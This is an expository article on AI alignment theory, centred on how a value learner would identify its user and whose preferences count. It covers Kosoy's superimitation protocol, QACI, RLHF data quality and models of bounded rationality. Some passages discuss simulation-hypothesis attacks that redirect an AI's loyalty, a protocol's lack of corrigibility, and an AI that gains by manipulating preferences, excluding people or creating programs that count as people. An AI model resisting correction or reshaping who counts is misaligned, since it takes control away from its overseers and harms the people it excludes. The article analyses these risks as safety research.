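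The new specification is simpler than PreDCA. In each hypothesis, the AI identifies all the agents and then the user. If it finds no user, or more than one, it discards the hypothesis. Otherwise it infers the user's utility function. In simplified notation, with ordinary probabilities over the remaining hypotheses, it follows the policy

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{\Theta} P(\Theta)\; \mathbb{E}_{\Theta}\big[\,U_{\text{user}(\Theta)} \mid \pi\,\big].$$

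Dewey's rule for value learners also averages over candidate utility functions, but it does not specify whose they are. Here the subscript shows which agent, in which hypothesis, each candidate belongs to.

In a more elaborate version, the possible users bargain with one another and fall back on the policy above if they can't agree. The article assumes a single user and leaves groups for later work, so it doesn't settle how a household AI should treat Ana and a flatmate.

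Superimitation requires an agent whose goals the AI can infer and whose performance it can improve on. The AI can infer a utility function more or less perfectly only from an agent that is close to optimal, which leaves no room for improvement. If the agent is less capable, the AI could do much better, but it may misread the agent's goals badly enough to cancel the benefit. Kosoy hopes that better hardware can give the AI enough of an advantage by letting it run computations faster than the user can, or run ones she can't run at all.

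Critics often object that people have no utility functions. Kosoy answers that the sun has no perfectly defined centre of mass either, since nobody can say exactly which particles belong to it, but astronomers still use the concept. She thinks that asking whether an AI is good for people already assumes that they have more or less definite values. She accepts that the theory may need changes if a person turns out to consist of several agents, or to want different things at different times, but prefers to begin with the simplest model. This is a reason to start by treating people as if they had utility functions, but it doesn't show that the approximation is accurate enough for someone who keeps buying doughnuts and wishes she didn't want them.

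### Why only the user's past counts

Kosoy's protocol uses Ana's program only as it was before the AI began to influence her. Like Hibbard's use of present-day ratings, this removes the AI's incentive to make people easier to please. The causal test also identifies when that influence began, because it shows when the AI's actions first affect her observations.

In Kosoy's design, the AI infers what Ana wants from its model of the world, without receiving any ratings or instructions, so it has no reward channel to tamper with. Hibbard's second agent, by contrast, has to question a simulated person.

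As with Hibbard's ratings, a sincere change of mind does not by itself change the AI's goal. If she becomes a vegetarian a year after the AI starts, how much that matters depends on her earlier utility function. That function may well include respect for her later choices, since most people want to go on making their own decisions, but the AI would have to have inferred this correctly.

According to Kosoy, one weakness of the protocol is that the AI would lack corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction from its operators. Once the AI is confident that it has found and understood its precursors, it will defer to people only as far as the inferred utility function requires. She considers corrigibility too vague a concept to build on, and suggests that tools for inspecting the AI's reasoning could reduce the danger.

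Martín Soto, an AI alignment researcher, takes this point further in *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA*. He grants that the user's utility function would probably favour leaving big decisions to future people. But human behaviour contains many systematic biases, and he doubts that even a very capable theory could separate what people agree on from the quirks of their civilisation. An AI that mistook such a quirk for a value would preserve it in the future it shaped.

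### A simulator in the user's place

A causal definition fails worst when the AI identifies the right role but assigns the wrong agent to it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described how this could happen to an AI that prefers simple hypotheses. Kosoy explained his argument in a 2022 interview on AXRP, where she said that it sounds absurd at first but had come to convince her.

To predict what its camera will show, an ordinary AI needs the laws of physics and a rule for locating its pixels in the physical world. That rule is long and looks arbitrary. Another universe, with fairly simple laws, might have inhabitants who want to influence ours. If they knew that someone here was building a powerful AI, they could simulate everything it observes and write the results somewhere easy to describe in terms of basic physics, such as the spins of certain electrons. The AI could then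 predict its observations by assuming that it lives in their simulation, and this may take fewer bits.

Suppose that the laws of our universe take 500 bits to describe and the rule for locating the pixels takes another 1,000. The laws of the other universe take 450 bits, and the place where its inhabitants write their results takes 300. Each extra bit halves a hypothesis's weight, so the simulation hypothesis is favoured by a factor of

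$$2^{1500 - 750} = 2^{750}.$$

Both hypotheses predict the same observations so far, so more evidence of the same kind will not change the odds. If the AI accepts the simulation hypothesis, it will believe that the simulators created it. An AI designed to serve its creators would then serve them instead of Ana, even though they may not exist.

Kosoy and Appel's framework addresses the cause of this problem. An ordinary AI of this kind, which they call Cartesian, treats its own observations and actions as basic parts of reality. In Ogren's example, such an AI would find it far too plausible that a fundamental constant of physics will double if all its pixels turn the same colour, because "all my pixels" is a short phrase in its own terms. A physicalist AI describes the whole universe from outside, with itself as one ordinary part. To state the same hypothesis, it must describe the pixels in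 terms of physics, which takes a great many bits.

Simulation hypotheses may still survive, and PreDCA relies on the classifier to catch them. Soto expects the classifier to struggle. He thinks attackers can resemble humans as closely as the AI's search through hypotheses allows, so the model of human thinking would have to be very precise. The classifier also could not use physical features such as blood or bone without first solving the problem of finding them in an unfamiliar world model. His main worry is that the AI must search an immense number of hypotheses to find the true one, and its designers would rely on approximate filters to remove every dangerous one, as in many other alignment proposals.

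Kosoy's later user test is a second defence. If only Ana passes the test in a simulation hypothesis, the hypothesis is harmless because the AI will still serve her. If Ana and the simulator both pass, the AI discards the hypothesis under the 2023 rule. An attack can therefore succeed only if the simulator passes and Ana fails.

In the discussion of these attacks, Kosoy argued that this would be hard to arrange. The simulated world must match everything the AI sees, or observation will refute the hypothesis. So the simulator must compute how the AI and Ana respond to each other, which reproduces the loop that identifies her. An objector suggested that the simulator could add tiny delays where the AI can't check, such as inside parts of Ana's brain. Kosoy replied that a slightly slower Ana would still be within the time limit.

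She was more concerned about a simulation that contains only a rough sketch of Ana. The sketch might be good enough to fool the camera but too crude to register as an agent, so someone else could be identified as the user. To prevent this, the protocol might have to accept rough sketches of agents as candidates. She answered the complaint that there are too many possible attacks to block by pointing out that cryptographers prove some systems secure against every attack of a given kind without listing the attacks. Her reply is fair in principle, but she does not yet have such a proof for her protocol.

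### The agreement conjecture

Kosoy would like to prove that a physicalist AI and its user must end up with similar beliefs. Robert Aumann proved a result of this type in 1976. If two people start from the same prior, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge between them, those probabilities must be equal. Two Cartesian agents don't really share a prior, because each one's prior is about its own observations.

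Suppose Alice is much more powerful than Bob. Simulators have more reason to deceive Alice, so a Cartesian Alice will take the idea of being in a simulation more seriously than Bob will. In the physicalist framework, Bob exists wherever his program runs. If Alice can observe Bob closely, anyone who simulates her experience must also run Bob. Bob should then think he is as likely to be in that simulation as Alice thinks she is.

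*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls this the Physicalist Agreement Conjecture. It holds that two physicalist agents in the same universe will converge to similar beliefs if they start with similar priors and share most of their evidence. If this is true and applies to Ana and her AI, the AI can't be led to any hypothesis that Ana would reject after seeing the same evidence and reasoning well about it, including the hypothesis that somebody else is the user.

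The conjecture has no proof, and it may not apply to Ana even if it is true. Kosoy leaves open whether people are physicalist agents and how closely a human prior resembles the one that designers would give the AI. The rough sketch of Ana is also a problem, because the real Ana would not recognise it as herself. An early version of the conjecture may also have been circular, because the proof might require the two agents to have similar utility functions, but the AI is supposed to learn Ana's utility function by identifying her correctly.

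### Which programs are running

All of this depends on the first step, which Soto argues does not work as intended. He imagines one program that tries to prove a set of axioms consistent and another that tries to prove it inconsistent. If one succeeds, the other must fail. Suppose only the first is running. A different result for the second would imply a different result for the first, so the world would look different, and the test would count both programs as running. The test therefore finds every program whose results the universe contains information about. A sufficiently detailed set of forecasts of Ana's choices might then count as a second Ana. Soto thought repairing this would take a theoretical breakthrough, which he considered unlikely.

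His other technical complaint, that the AI in the original framework could give only positive value to running a computation, has held up better. Such an AI could value Ana's happiness but not the prevention of her pain. The AI plans for the worst case among the possibilities it considers, and the original bridge transform always included the possibility that every computation is running. If pain is bad, the worst case therefore includes it whatever the AI does, so trying to prevent it cannot improve that case.

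Ogren's 2025 article removes the restriction. His revised transform starts from the possibilities that commit the universe to running as few computations as the hypothesis permits, so preventing a computation can make a difference. Kosoy has since noted in her own article that the problem now seems to have a satisfactory solution.

The framework still does not define how many copies of a computation are running. Soto points out that most people think numbers matter morally, so their inferred values may fit badly into an AI that cannot count copies.

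### Where the protocol stands

Later notes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* rename the protocol again, to Computational Superimitation, and rename the underlying framework to Formal Computational Realism. The older names were still in use in April 2025, when Ogren called Physicalist Superimitation a proposed solution to the alignment problem.

The 2023 article describes the protocol as informal, and work published since then has mostly been on the mathematics around it. The two new papers from 2025 on Kosoy's author page are about online learning and decision-making under uncertainty, not identifying users. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding appeal for her research group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, Kosoy lists only herself and Appel as members and asks for money to hire a third. The appeal raised nothing, although the group had spent about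 $400,000 from other funders in the previous year.

The weaknesses Kosoy lists include the lack of corrigibility, the lack of any concrete plan for the classifier, and the definition of a precursor, which she says may have major conceptual holes. The user test also does not address one version of Soto's worry about the search, that the dangerous process might arise inside the procedure that updates the hypotheses instead of inside any one hypothesis. Kosoy answers that the AI would use an algorithm with a mathematical guarantee, or at least a well-supported conjecture, that it converges to the truth. No such algorithm exists yet for the kind of AI she has in mind.

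She nevertheless hopes that someone will build a superintelligent AI on this design or a successor to it. A critic hoped that she and Appel would not do so on their own authority. She replied that researchers would first have to develop the theory much further and test its assumptions against other sciences and in scaled-down models. She would support a global moratorium that bound her own group. Without one, she would not commit to waiting for academic consensus while other projects went ahead.

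### Locating a person through recorded data

A live connection is not the only causal link that could identify Ana. She also leaves traces, and two other proposals start from those.

In 2012 Christiano proposed a formal version of indirect normativity, the strategy of defining an AI's goal as the outcome of a process of reflection instead of stating the goal directly. The designers would collect a large amount of data about one person, such as measurements of her brain, and define her mathematically as the simplest model that accounts for the data. They would then describe an imaginary situation in which the modeled person has immense time and computing power to decide what the AI should pursue. The AI's goal would be the utility function she wrote down at the end. Nobody would have to run the process, since the AI could reason about its likely result.

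This avoids inferring Ana's values from her purchases. She could explain that she buys doughnuts out of weakness, so the AI would not have to work that out. But the simplest model of the data may describe the scanner that took the measurements instead of Ana, much as an AI trained on labelled pictures can learn about the camera's images. It could also describe a simulator that deliberately produces the data, which is the failure Kosoy's framework is meant to prevent.

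In *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, Tamsin Leake presents a related design called QACI ("question-answer counterfactual interval"). Before the AI starts, Ana saves a long random file, the question. Some days later she saves a second file, the answer. In each hypothesis about the universe, the AI locates the question file, supposes that it had contained different text, and works out what Ana would have written in the answer file. The designers can then define the AI's goal using her answers to questions that nobody actually asked her. An answer may include a further question for another imagined Ana, who can continue the work.

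The random file is easy to recognise. If it is 1,000 bits long, unrelated data at any given place has a $2^{-1000}$ chance of matching it, so practically every match is the original or a copy. The plan still needs a rule for choosing between the original and a backup.

QACI doesn't need a test for identifying humans or agents, or a boundary between Ana and her surroundings. Everything in the flat during those few days contributes to the answer. This lets Ana use a calculator or consult a friend, but if she leaves the question to her chatbot, the AI's goal will be whatever the chatbot writes.

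## When the definition leaves people out or lets machines in

An AI may overlook people who should count or accept machines in their place, whether it identifies humans by labels, signs of agency, biology or causal history. A definition that works at first can also fail later if the AI can score higher by changing who meets the definition.

### People who fit no model of choice

A value learner may treat choices it can't explain as noise, and its designers may do the same before it receives any data. Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes the process, paid annotators rank possible outputs, and developers use the rankings to build a reward model that can score any output. They then train the language model to produce outputs with higher scores. The annotators stand in for everyone the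 model will serve, so a developer who discards one annotator's answers removes that person from the evidence about what people want.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of these answers are not preferences, because people answer questions on which they have no opinion, make up a preference on the spot, or read the same question in different ways. These problems are common in the value judgments that matter most to alignment. Removing highly inconsistent annotators from two RLHF datasets flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

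Excluding inconsistent annotators can reverse a verdict. Suppose ten annotators judge whether a reply is harmful. Six are consistent, and four of those six call it harmful. The other four often contradict themselves, and all of them call this reply harmless. The full group votes six to four that the reply is harmless, but excluding the inconsistent annotators changes the result to four to two that it is harmful.

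Keeping inconsistent answers can bias what the AI learns, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that the inconsistency leaned in particular directions instead of averaging out. But removing them can exclude people whose preferences matter. Ana's grandfather, who has dementia, may answer the same question in two ways within an hour. A consistency filter would drop him, and the AI would learn nothing about what he wants, although he plainly prefers a warm room to a cold one. Designers can avoid some of this harm by deciding separately whose answers are reliable evidence and whose interests the AI should serve.

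### People missing from the data

Other people are left out because nobody asked them about their preferences. Prolific, a platform that supplies paid research participants, had about 168,000 active workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, according to figures in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). Such a pool excludes anyone who never goes online. A reward model built from it will still score outputs about people outside the pool, because it assigns a score to every possible output. It has to extrapolate their preferences from those of people in the pool.

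An AI can also learn a distorted idea of what a human is if its training data leaves out some groups. In Isaac Asimov's novel *Robots and Empire*, robots on the planet Solaria recognise people as human only if they speak with a Solarian accent. The robots can therefore attack visitors without breaking the law that forbids them to harm humans. The Solarians chose this rule, but an AI could learn a similar one by accident. If every recording labelled "human" came from the same region, the AI could not tell from the labels whether "human" meant any person or only someone with that region's accent.

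Future people have made no choices yet, so recruiting more participants would not add them to the data. It is also unclear which of our descendants would count as human. Sauchelli's *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* compares two theories of what we are. According to animalism, each of us is a human organism, whereas on the psychological approach each of us is a mind, which could in principle cease to exist while the body lives on.

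Sauchelli imagines that environmental damage gives all our descendants inherited traits that make them a new species, although they still speak some of our languages and appreciate most of our culture. A test for the human genome might reject them. A test for similar minds would accept them, but it might also accept some AI systems. Sauchelli challenges people who write about human extinction to define "us" broadly enough to include such descendants and narrowly enough to exclude dangerous machines. The philosopher Toby Ord extends "humanity" to any new kinds of moral agents that people bring about. If a value learner used that definition, it might be able to add members to humanity by building new moral agents.

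### Other sentient beings

Some critics think a definition limited to humans is wrong even if it includes every human. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), for example, extrapolates only the wishes of humans alive today. An AI that followed it would protect Ana's dog only to the extent that people, on reflection, cared about dogs.

The critics compare this limit to a version of CEV that consults only men, or only the head of the company that builds the AI. The people consulted might care about everyone else as much as about themselves, but nobody outside the group would want to depend on that. The critics think animals would be in a worse position, because factory farming suggests that people give animal suffering little weight.

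Suppose a project brings people benefits worth 10 and causes animals harm worth 40. If people would on reflection give animal suffering a tenth of the weight of their own, an AI that consulted only people would score the project at

$$10 - 0.1 \times 40 = 6$$

and go ahead. An AI that counted the animals directly would score it at $10 - 40 = -30$ and refuse.

These critics propose instead to extrapolate the wishes of every sentient being, meaning every being that can have good or bad experiences. They worry especially about digital minds, because copying one might take few resources and people might not recognise its suffering. Even a small chance of human indifference could therefore lead to suffering on an enormous scale.

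Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has answered that human preferences already include concern for animals. He doubts that people have a reason to build a machine that cares more about animals than people do. Yudkowsky worries that extrapolated animal wishes could be very unlike ours and that acting on them could have results we would hate. He also thinks including animals would be unfair to the many people who don't want them included.

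The critics respond to the worry about alien wishes by saying that a predator's desire to hunt would count, but so would its prey's much stronger desire not to suffer. This assumes that the AI adds up wishes by their strength. CEV instead acts where wishes converge, and a fox's and a rabbit's may never converge. The critics' reply on fairness is more convincing. Yudkowsky would include young children and people who have never heard of AI because it would be unfair to leave out those who have no power over the decision, and animals have no power over it either.

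The critics concede that trying their version might make things worse. An AI that valued digital minds might create huge numbers of them and then misjudge whether they were suffering. Opponents might also fight the idea so hard that animals end up with less protection. A value learner faces a further difficulty because nobody knows what a squirrel would want if it could reflect. But the AI can include animals without solving this problem. It can see that Ana's dog avoids pain, and can count that pain without working out the dog's considered views on the future.

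### Machines in the human data

Workers who supply preference data can let a chatbot answer for them, and the answers will still be recorded as human. In an early study measuring language model use among online workers, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to summarise medical abstracts. They had trained a classifier on summaries written by people for an earlier study and on others generated by ChatGPT. Of the 46 new summaries, the classifier gave 21 at least a 50% chance of being machine-written, and 15 at least 98%. They therefore estimated that workers had used language models for 33 to 46% of the summaries.

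The sample was small, and summarising is an ideal task to hand to a chatbot. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up on Prolific, estimated that about a third of 168 workers had used a language model. The researchers then split 720 more workers into nine groups, which received different requests not to use AI and faced different obstacles to copying text. Directly asking workers not to use AI and showing them the abstract as an image together cut the estimated rate from 27.6% to 15.9%. The summaries that looked machine-written preserved more of the important keywords than the others, so an ordinary quality check could favour them over human work.

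Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, asked Prolific participants whether they had used language models to answer open-ended questions, and 34% said they had. The sample was about 800 people, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a laboratory that repeatedly saw signs of language models in up to 45% of submissions. One sign was the phrase "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do".

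More recent measurements differ greatly between platforms. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) reports a survey of 250 people, run in July and August 2025, on how they felt about drones collecting their data. The researchers looked for signs of AI use, such as pasted text, and flagged under 10% of participants in some groups on Prolific but over 80% on Mechanical Turk. None of the 50 Prolific participants asked not to use AI appeared to use it. The researchers could not confirm which answers a machine had written, or distinguish participants who had a chatbot correct their grammar from those who had it make up their opinions.

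Sehgal and colleagues came closest to observing the behaviour directly. They obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who used it at least weekly and matched them with their Prolific records from December 2022 to February 2026. Although 68% of these workers used ChatGPT for a study at least once, it contributed to only 7,100 of their 712,930 submissions, or 1%. This difference helps explain why Zhang and colleagues reported a much higher figure, since they counted people who had ever used a language model rather than the share of answers it affected. The 1% may be too low, because most of the workers also used other AI services whose records the researchers did not collect.

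Just 21 workers were responsible for 64% of the AI-assisted submissions. Just over half of these submissions contained machine-supplied answers about subjective matters such as attitudes and preferences, the information a value learner needs. Workers also had little financial reason to stop, because researchers approved payment for 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions. These included all 60 for which Sehgal and colleagues could confirm that the instructions prohibited AI and that a payment decision had been made.

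Estimates of how often AI agents complete entire surveys by themselves are less consistent. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and flagged 11 to 16% on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% elsewhere. The flagged answers looked more like the work of old-fashioned scripts than of language models. Prolific funded the study and built the detector. The political scientist Sean Westwood objects in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) that outside researchers can't check the results because Prolific hasn't released the detector to them.

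*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that between 6 and 41% of respondents failed its tests for AI, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. If humans online failed as often as the people tested in person, and every agent failed, agents would make up about 4 to 40% of respondents. But bored online workers probably fail more often than people tested in person, so some of the failures may come from inattentive humans.

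How much damage a given share does depends partly on how uniform the machine's answers are. If a fraction $m$ of the answers come from a machine, and people choose "yes" with frequency $h$ while the machine does so with frequency $q$, the data will show

$$(1-m)h + mq.$$

Suppose people are evenly divided on a question and the machine always answers "yes". If 1% of the answers come from the machine, 50.5% of all answers will be "yes", which hardly matters. At 30% the figure rises to 65%, and at 80% it reaches 90%. Minority opinions also become rarer in the data, because machine answers replace those of people who might have held them. This concern is realistic, since Zhang and colleagues found machine answers to be more uniform and more positive than human ones.

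Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, corrupted the preference labels used to train reward models. Corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels halved the reward signal, so a reward model would probably lose very little of the signal at the 1% rate on Prolific. It could lose almost all of it at the rate Xu and Malkin found on Mechanical Turk, and its developers might not notice, because the standard measure of accuracy barely changed as the corruption increased. With half the labels corrupted, selecting the outputs that the reward model scored highest worked no better than selecting at random, even though the model's scores kept rising.

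Filters can remove answers that a machine wrote entirely, but answers that a person reached with a machine's help are harder to classify. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (Lin, 2026) distinguishes full delegation to a machine from partial mediation, in which consulting a machine shapes how a person arrives at an answer. If Ana asks her chatbot which of two plans is better and sincerely agrees with its choice, the preference is hers. A value-learning system would be right to respect that preference, but wrong to treat it as independent evidence of what people prefer without such advice.

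### When the AI gains by changing who counts

The workers wanted to save time and had no wish to change anyone's idea of a human. An AI that acts on its definition could have such a motive. Suppose it tries to maximise the average satisfaction of everyone who counts after it has acted:

$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{1}{|S_a|}\sum_{i \in S_a} u_i(a).$$

Here $S_a$ is the set of members after action $a$, and $u_i(a)$ is how satisfied member $i$ is at that point. The AI can raise this score by helping people, which is what its designers want. It can also raise it by changing what people want, as Hibbard's smile-seeking machine would, by creating members who are easy to please, or by removing members who are hard to please.

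If Ana's satisfaction is 0.9 and her grandfather's is 0.1, the average is 0.5. If the AI stops counting him as a person because of his dementia, its score rises to 0.9, though neither of their lives has improved. Adding up satisfaction instead of averaging it would remove this incentive, since the total would fall from 1.0 to 0.9. But the AI could then raise its score by creating new things that count as people. A thousand simple programs that each counted as a person with a satisfaction of 0.1 would add 100 to the score.

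If the AI ran its own quality checks, it could exclude people from the data by setting the standard of consistency at whatever level removed inconvenient answers. The filter that Ghafouri and colleagues applied for honest reasons changed nearly a fifth of the majority verdicts without altering anyone's reply. An AI free to choose among many reasonable-looking filters could probably change more.

### Fixing the list, staying uncertain, or asking

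One remedy is to fix both the members and their wishes at a set date, as Hibbard's list does and as Kosoy's past-only rule does for a single user. This removes all three incentives, but it makes any mistake on the list permanent, such as including a chatbot by accident or overlooking a group of people. A child born to Ana next year would matter only as much as the listed members had wanted children like hers to matter. After 120 years almost everyone on the list would be dead, and the AI would still rank their wishes above those of the living. Fixing a date also wouldn't help an AI that had already accepted a simulation hypothesis and mistaken the simulator for its user.

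A less rigid version, which the critics of human-only CEV favour, admits new beings once they exist but judges each action by the wishes of those who exist when the AI chooses it. The AI can't justify creating a million contented programs on the grounds that they will be contented, because the present members have to want them first. The critics expect those members to foresee the danger of being outnumbered, provided they reflect well. That may be too optimistic if the change is gradual. If the membership grows by 10% a year through newcomers who always approve the next group, the newcomers will outnumber the original members within eight years, since $1.1^8 \approx 2.14$.

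The AI could instead remain uncertain about who counts, and weight each being's satisfaction by the probability $p_i$ that it does:

$$\sum_i p_i\, u_i(a).$$

Weighting each candidate by its probability of being a person gives Ana's dog and an emulation of Ana some protection while the question is open, but many doubtful cases could together outweigh the clear ones. A million programs, each with a 1% chance of being a person, would carry as much weight as 10,000 people, and an AI that could easily write such programs would have a reason to do so. Designers could ignore every probability below some threshold, but any real person who fell below it would then have no protection.

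Uncertainty encourages honest investigation only if the AI regards who counts as human as a fact that it can't influence. Suppose it gives an emulation a 30% chance of counting as human and plans an experiment that is equally likely to move this to 50% or 10%. The average is still 30%, so the AI can't expect to raise the figure by running the experiment. But if the emulation's status depends on what people say in a poll next year, the AI can raise the figure by campaigning.

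Asking people also takes time, and their answers may be poor evidence. Few have a settled opinion about emulations, so many would improvise answers like those Ghafouri and colleagues describe. In Wu's test, an experimenter secretly swapped the preferences people had just expressed, and 91% of the swaps went undetected. If the AI recorded Ana's answer wrongly and read it back to her, she might well confirm the error. A chatbot might answer some of the questions, and future people and animals can't answer any.

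Each remedy fails in different cases, so combining them seems better than relying on one. The designers could fix a starting group and let its members admit others through a slow public procedure that the AI doesn't run. Meanwhile, the AI would avoid irreversible harm to any being whose status was in doubt. Ana's child would have a way to join, and a million newly written programs would not be admitted automatically. Her dog would still depend on the goodwill of the people in the starting group.

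## Models of bounded rationality and how preferences are inferred with them

An AI that knows which behaviour is Ana's still needs a model of her planner, the process that turns her reward function into her choices. Each model of bounded rationality allows for different mistakes, so the same purchases can imply different preferences depending on the model.

Suppose Ana walks home past the bakery on 100 days. Each time, she can buy a doughnut now or walk one more period (say, twenty minutes) to a café that serves a salad she likes. She buys the doughnut 73 times.

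### Noisy rationality

Machine learning researchers most often assume noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality. On this model, people choose better options more often but sometimes slip. The probability of choosing option $c$ is

$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)]}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c')]}},$$

where $\mathbb{E}[U(c)]$ is the option's expected utility and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows she comes closer to always choosing the best. If $\beta = 1$ and there are two options, she picks the better one 73% of the time when it is 1 unit better, 88% when it is 2 units better and 98% when it is 4 units better.

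The AI would therefore conclude that Ana values the doughnut about 1 unit more than the salad. It can't tell from her choices how large a unit is, because a gap of half a unit with $\beta = 2$ fits them equally well. In the calculations below, $\beta$ stays at 1.

On this model, worse mistakes are rarer and no mistakes are systematic, so whichever of the two Ana buys more often must be the one she values more. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, note that under this formula the odds between two options also never depend on what else is available. Suppose a second bakery opens next door and sells identical doughnuts. The odds between the salad and each bakery's doughnut stay the same, so the model predicts that Ana's salad purchases will drop from 27% to about 16%, even though the new bakery sells nothing she couldn't already buy.

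Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, object that under noisy rationality the probability of choosing an option depends only on how good it is, not on how hard it is to find that out. In their example, an agent in a maze prefers an orange star to a blue one when both are easy to reach. When the route to the orange star becomes harder to work out, but not longer, the agent settles for the blue one. Noisy rationality can't explain the change, because neither star's value has changed.

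### Hyperbolic discounting

Someone with hyperbolic discounting gives a reward less weight the longer she has to wait for it. The weight falls steeply at first and then more slowly. Evans and colleagues divide the utility $U$ of a reward by a factor that grows with the delay $d$:

$$\frac{U}{1 + kd}.$$

The constant $k$ sets how strongly a person discounts delayed rewards. With $k = 1$ and delays in days, she takes \$100 now over \$110 tomorrow, because the \$110 is worth only \$55 to her today. But she prefers \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days, since $110/32$ is more than $100/31$. When the thirtieth day arrives, she changes her mind and takes the \$100. Someone who discounted by the same percentage every day would never reverse her choice, because an extra 30 days would shrink both values by the same factor.

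Now suppose that Ana values the doughnut at 6 and the salad at 10, and that $k = 1$ with delays in periods. At the bakery window, the doughnut is available now and the salad one period later, so she compares

$$\frac{6}{1+0} = 6 \quad\text{with}\quad \frac{10}{1+1} = 5.$$

If Ana chooses noisily between 6 and 5, she buys the doughnut 73% of the time. The prediction is the same as before, but in this model she values the salad 4 units more than the doughnut. The AI could not work out which model is right from any number of further purchases at the window.

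The AI could instead ask Ana to place a binding order one period before she reaches the bakery. The doughnut is then one period away and the salad two. If she discounts hyperbolically, she compares $6/2 = 3$ with $10/3 \approx 3.33$ and orders the doughnut about 42% of the time. Noisy rationality alone still predicts 73%, because waiting makes no difference in that model. If she ordered the doughnut 8 times out of 20, the result would favour hyperbolic discounting over noisy rationality alone by about 120 to 1.

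Advance orders still understate how much she prefers the salad. If the AI applied noisy rationality to them, it would infer a gap of only a third of a unit instead of 4. Asking her earlier doesn't solve this. With two or three periods' notice, the doughnut's share falls to about 38%, but with more notice it climbs back towards 50%, because both meals are so far off that neither matters much to her. To recover the gap of 4, the AI has to model the discounting and undo it. This treats the discounting as an error, which is an assumption about Ana that the AI can't confirm from her purchases.

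A person who discounts in this way must also predict her own later choices when she plans. Evans and colleagues describe a naive agent, who assumes that her future self will weigh the options as she does now, and a sophisticated agent, who knows that her future self will give in to whatever is close. Both use the rule

$$\mathrm{EU}_{s,d}[a] = \frac{U(s,a)}{1+kd} + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{EU}_{s',\,d+1}[a']\big],$$

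which gives the expected utility of action $a$ in state $s$, seen from $d$ steps earlier. Here $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and the next action. The naive agent predicts $a'$ as if the delay were still $d+1$, while the sophisticated agent resets it to zero. A naive Ana would set out for the café every day and often stop at the bakery. A sophisticated one might take a longer street to avoid the bakery, or order ahead.

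### False beliefs and short plans

Ana may be wrong about the café. An agent with uncertain beliefs gives each possible state $s$ of the world a probability $p(s)$. After an observation $o$, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, $p(s \mid o) \propto p(s)\,p(o \mid s)$, and uses the result to calculate expected utilities. Suppose that Ana doesn't discount but thinks the café runs out of salad half the time. Walking on is then worth $0.5 \times 10 = 5$ to her, against 6 for the doughnut, so she buys the doughnut 73% of the time. If the café never runs out, her mistake is a false belief, which the AI could correct with one message.

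A person may also have limited planning depth, which means she considers the consequences of her actions only up to a certain point. Suppose the salad is worth 5 to Ana while she eats it and another 5 later in the evening, because she feels better. If her planning stops at the meal, she again compares 6 with 5.

All four explanations fit the 73 purchases equally well, but they make different predictions about what she would do if her situation changed.

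| Explanation | What Ana values more | At the bakery | Ordering one period ahead | Told the café has salad | Led to think about the evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise alone | Doughnut, by 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Salad, by 4 | 73% | 42% | 73% | 73% |
| False belief | Salad, by 4 | 73% | 73% | 2% | 73% |
| Short planning | Salad, by 4 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 2% |

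The percentages are the share of doughnuts. A real person probably has several of these limits at once, so the differences would be less clear.

### Thinking as a cost

A list of known errors will always be incomplete. Resource rationality tries to derive the errors from one principle, which is that people make the best use of limited and costly computation. In a simple version, a person chooses how many steps of thought $n$ to spend on a decision so that

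$$n^* = \arg\max_n\; \big(\mathbb{E}[U(\text{choice after } n \text{ steps})] - \text{cost}(n)\big).$$

Suppose Ana gets 6 units of utility from buying her usual doughnut without thinking. She could find a meal worth 7 on average by comparing every menu on the street, but the effort would reduce her utility by 2, leaving her with 5, so habit is the better policy. When she chooses a flat, the same effort might gain her 30, so she should think hard.

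Noisy rationality can itself be derived from a cost of this kind. Suppose that choosing precisely takes effort, and that a person is rewarded for leaving her choice partly to chance. She then maximises

$$\sum_c P(c)\,U(c) + \frac{1}{\beta}H(P),$$

where $H(P)$ is the entropy of her choices, a measure of how random they are. The solution is the Boltzmann formula. With $\beta = 1$ and a doughnut 1 unit better than the salad, always buying the doughnut scores 1.00 and tossing a coin scores 1.19. Buying it 73% of the time scores 1.31, which is the maximum. But this version charges the same price for precision in every decision, while a more realistic one would charge more when the better option is harder to find.

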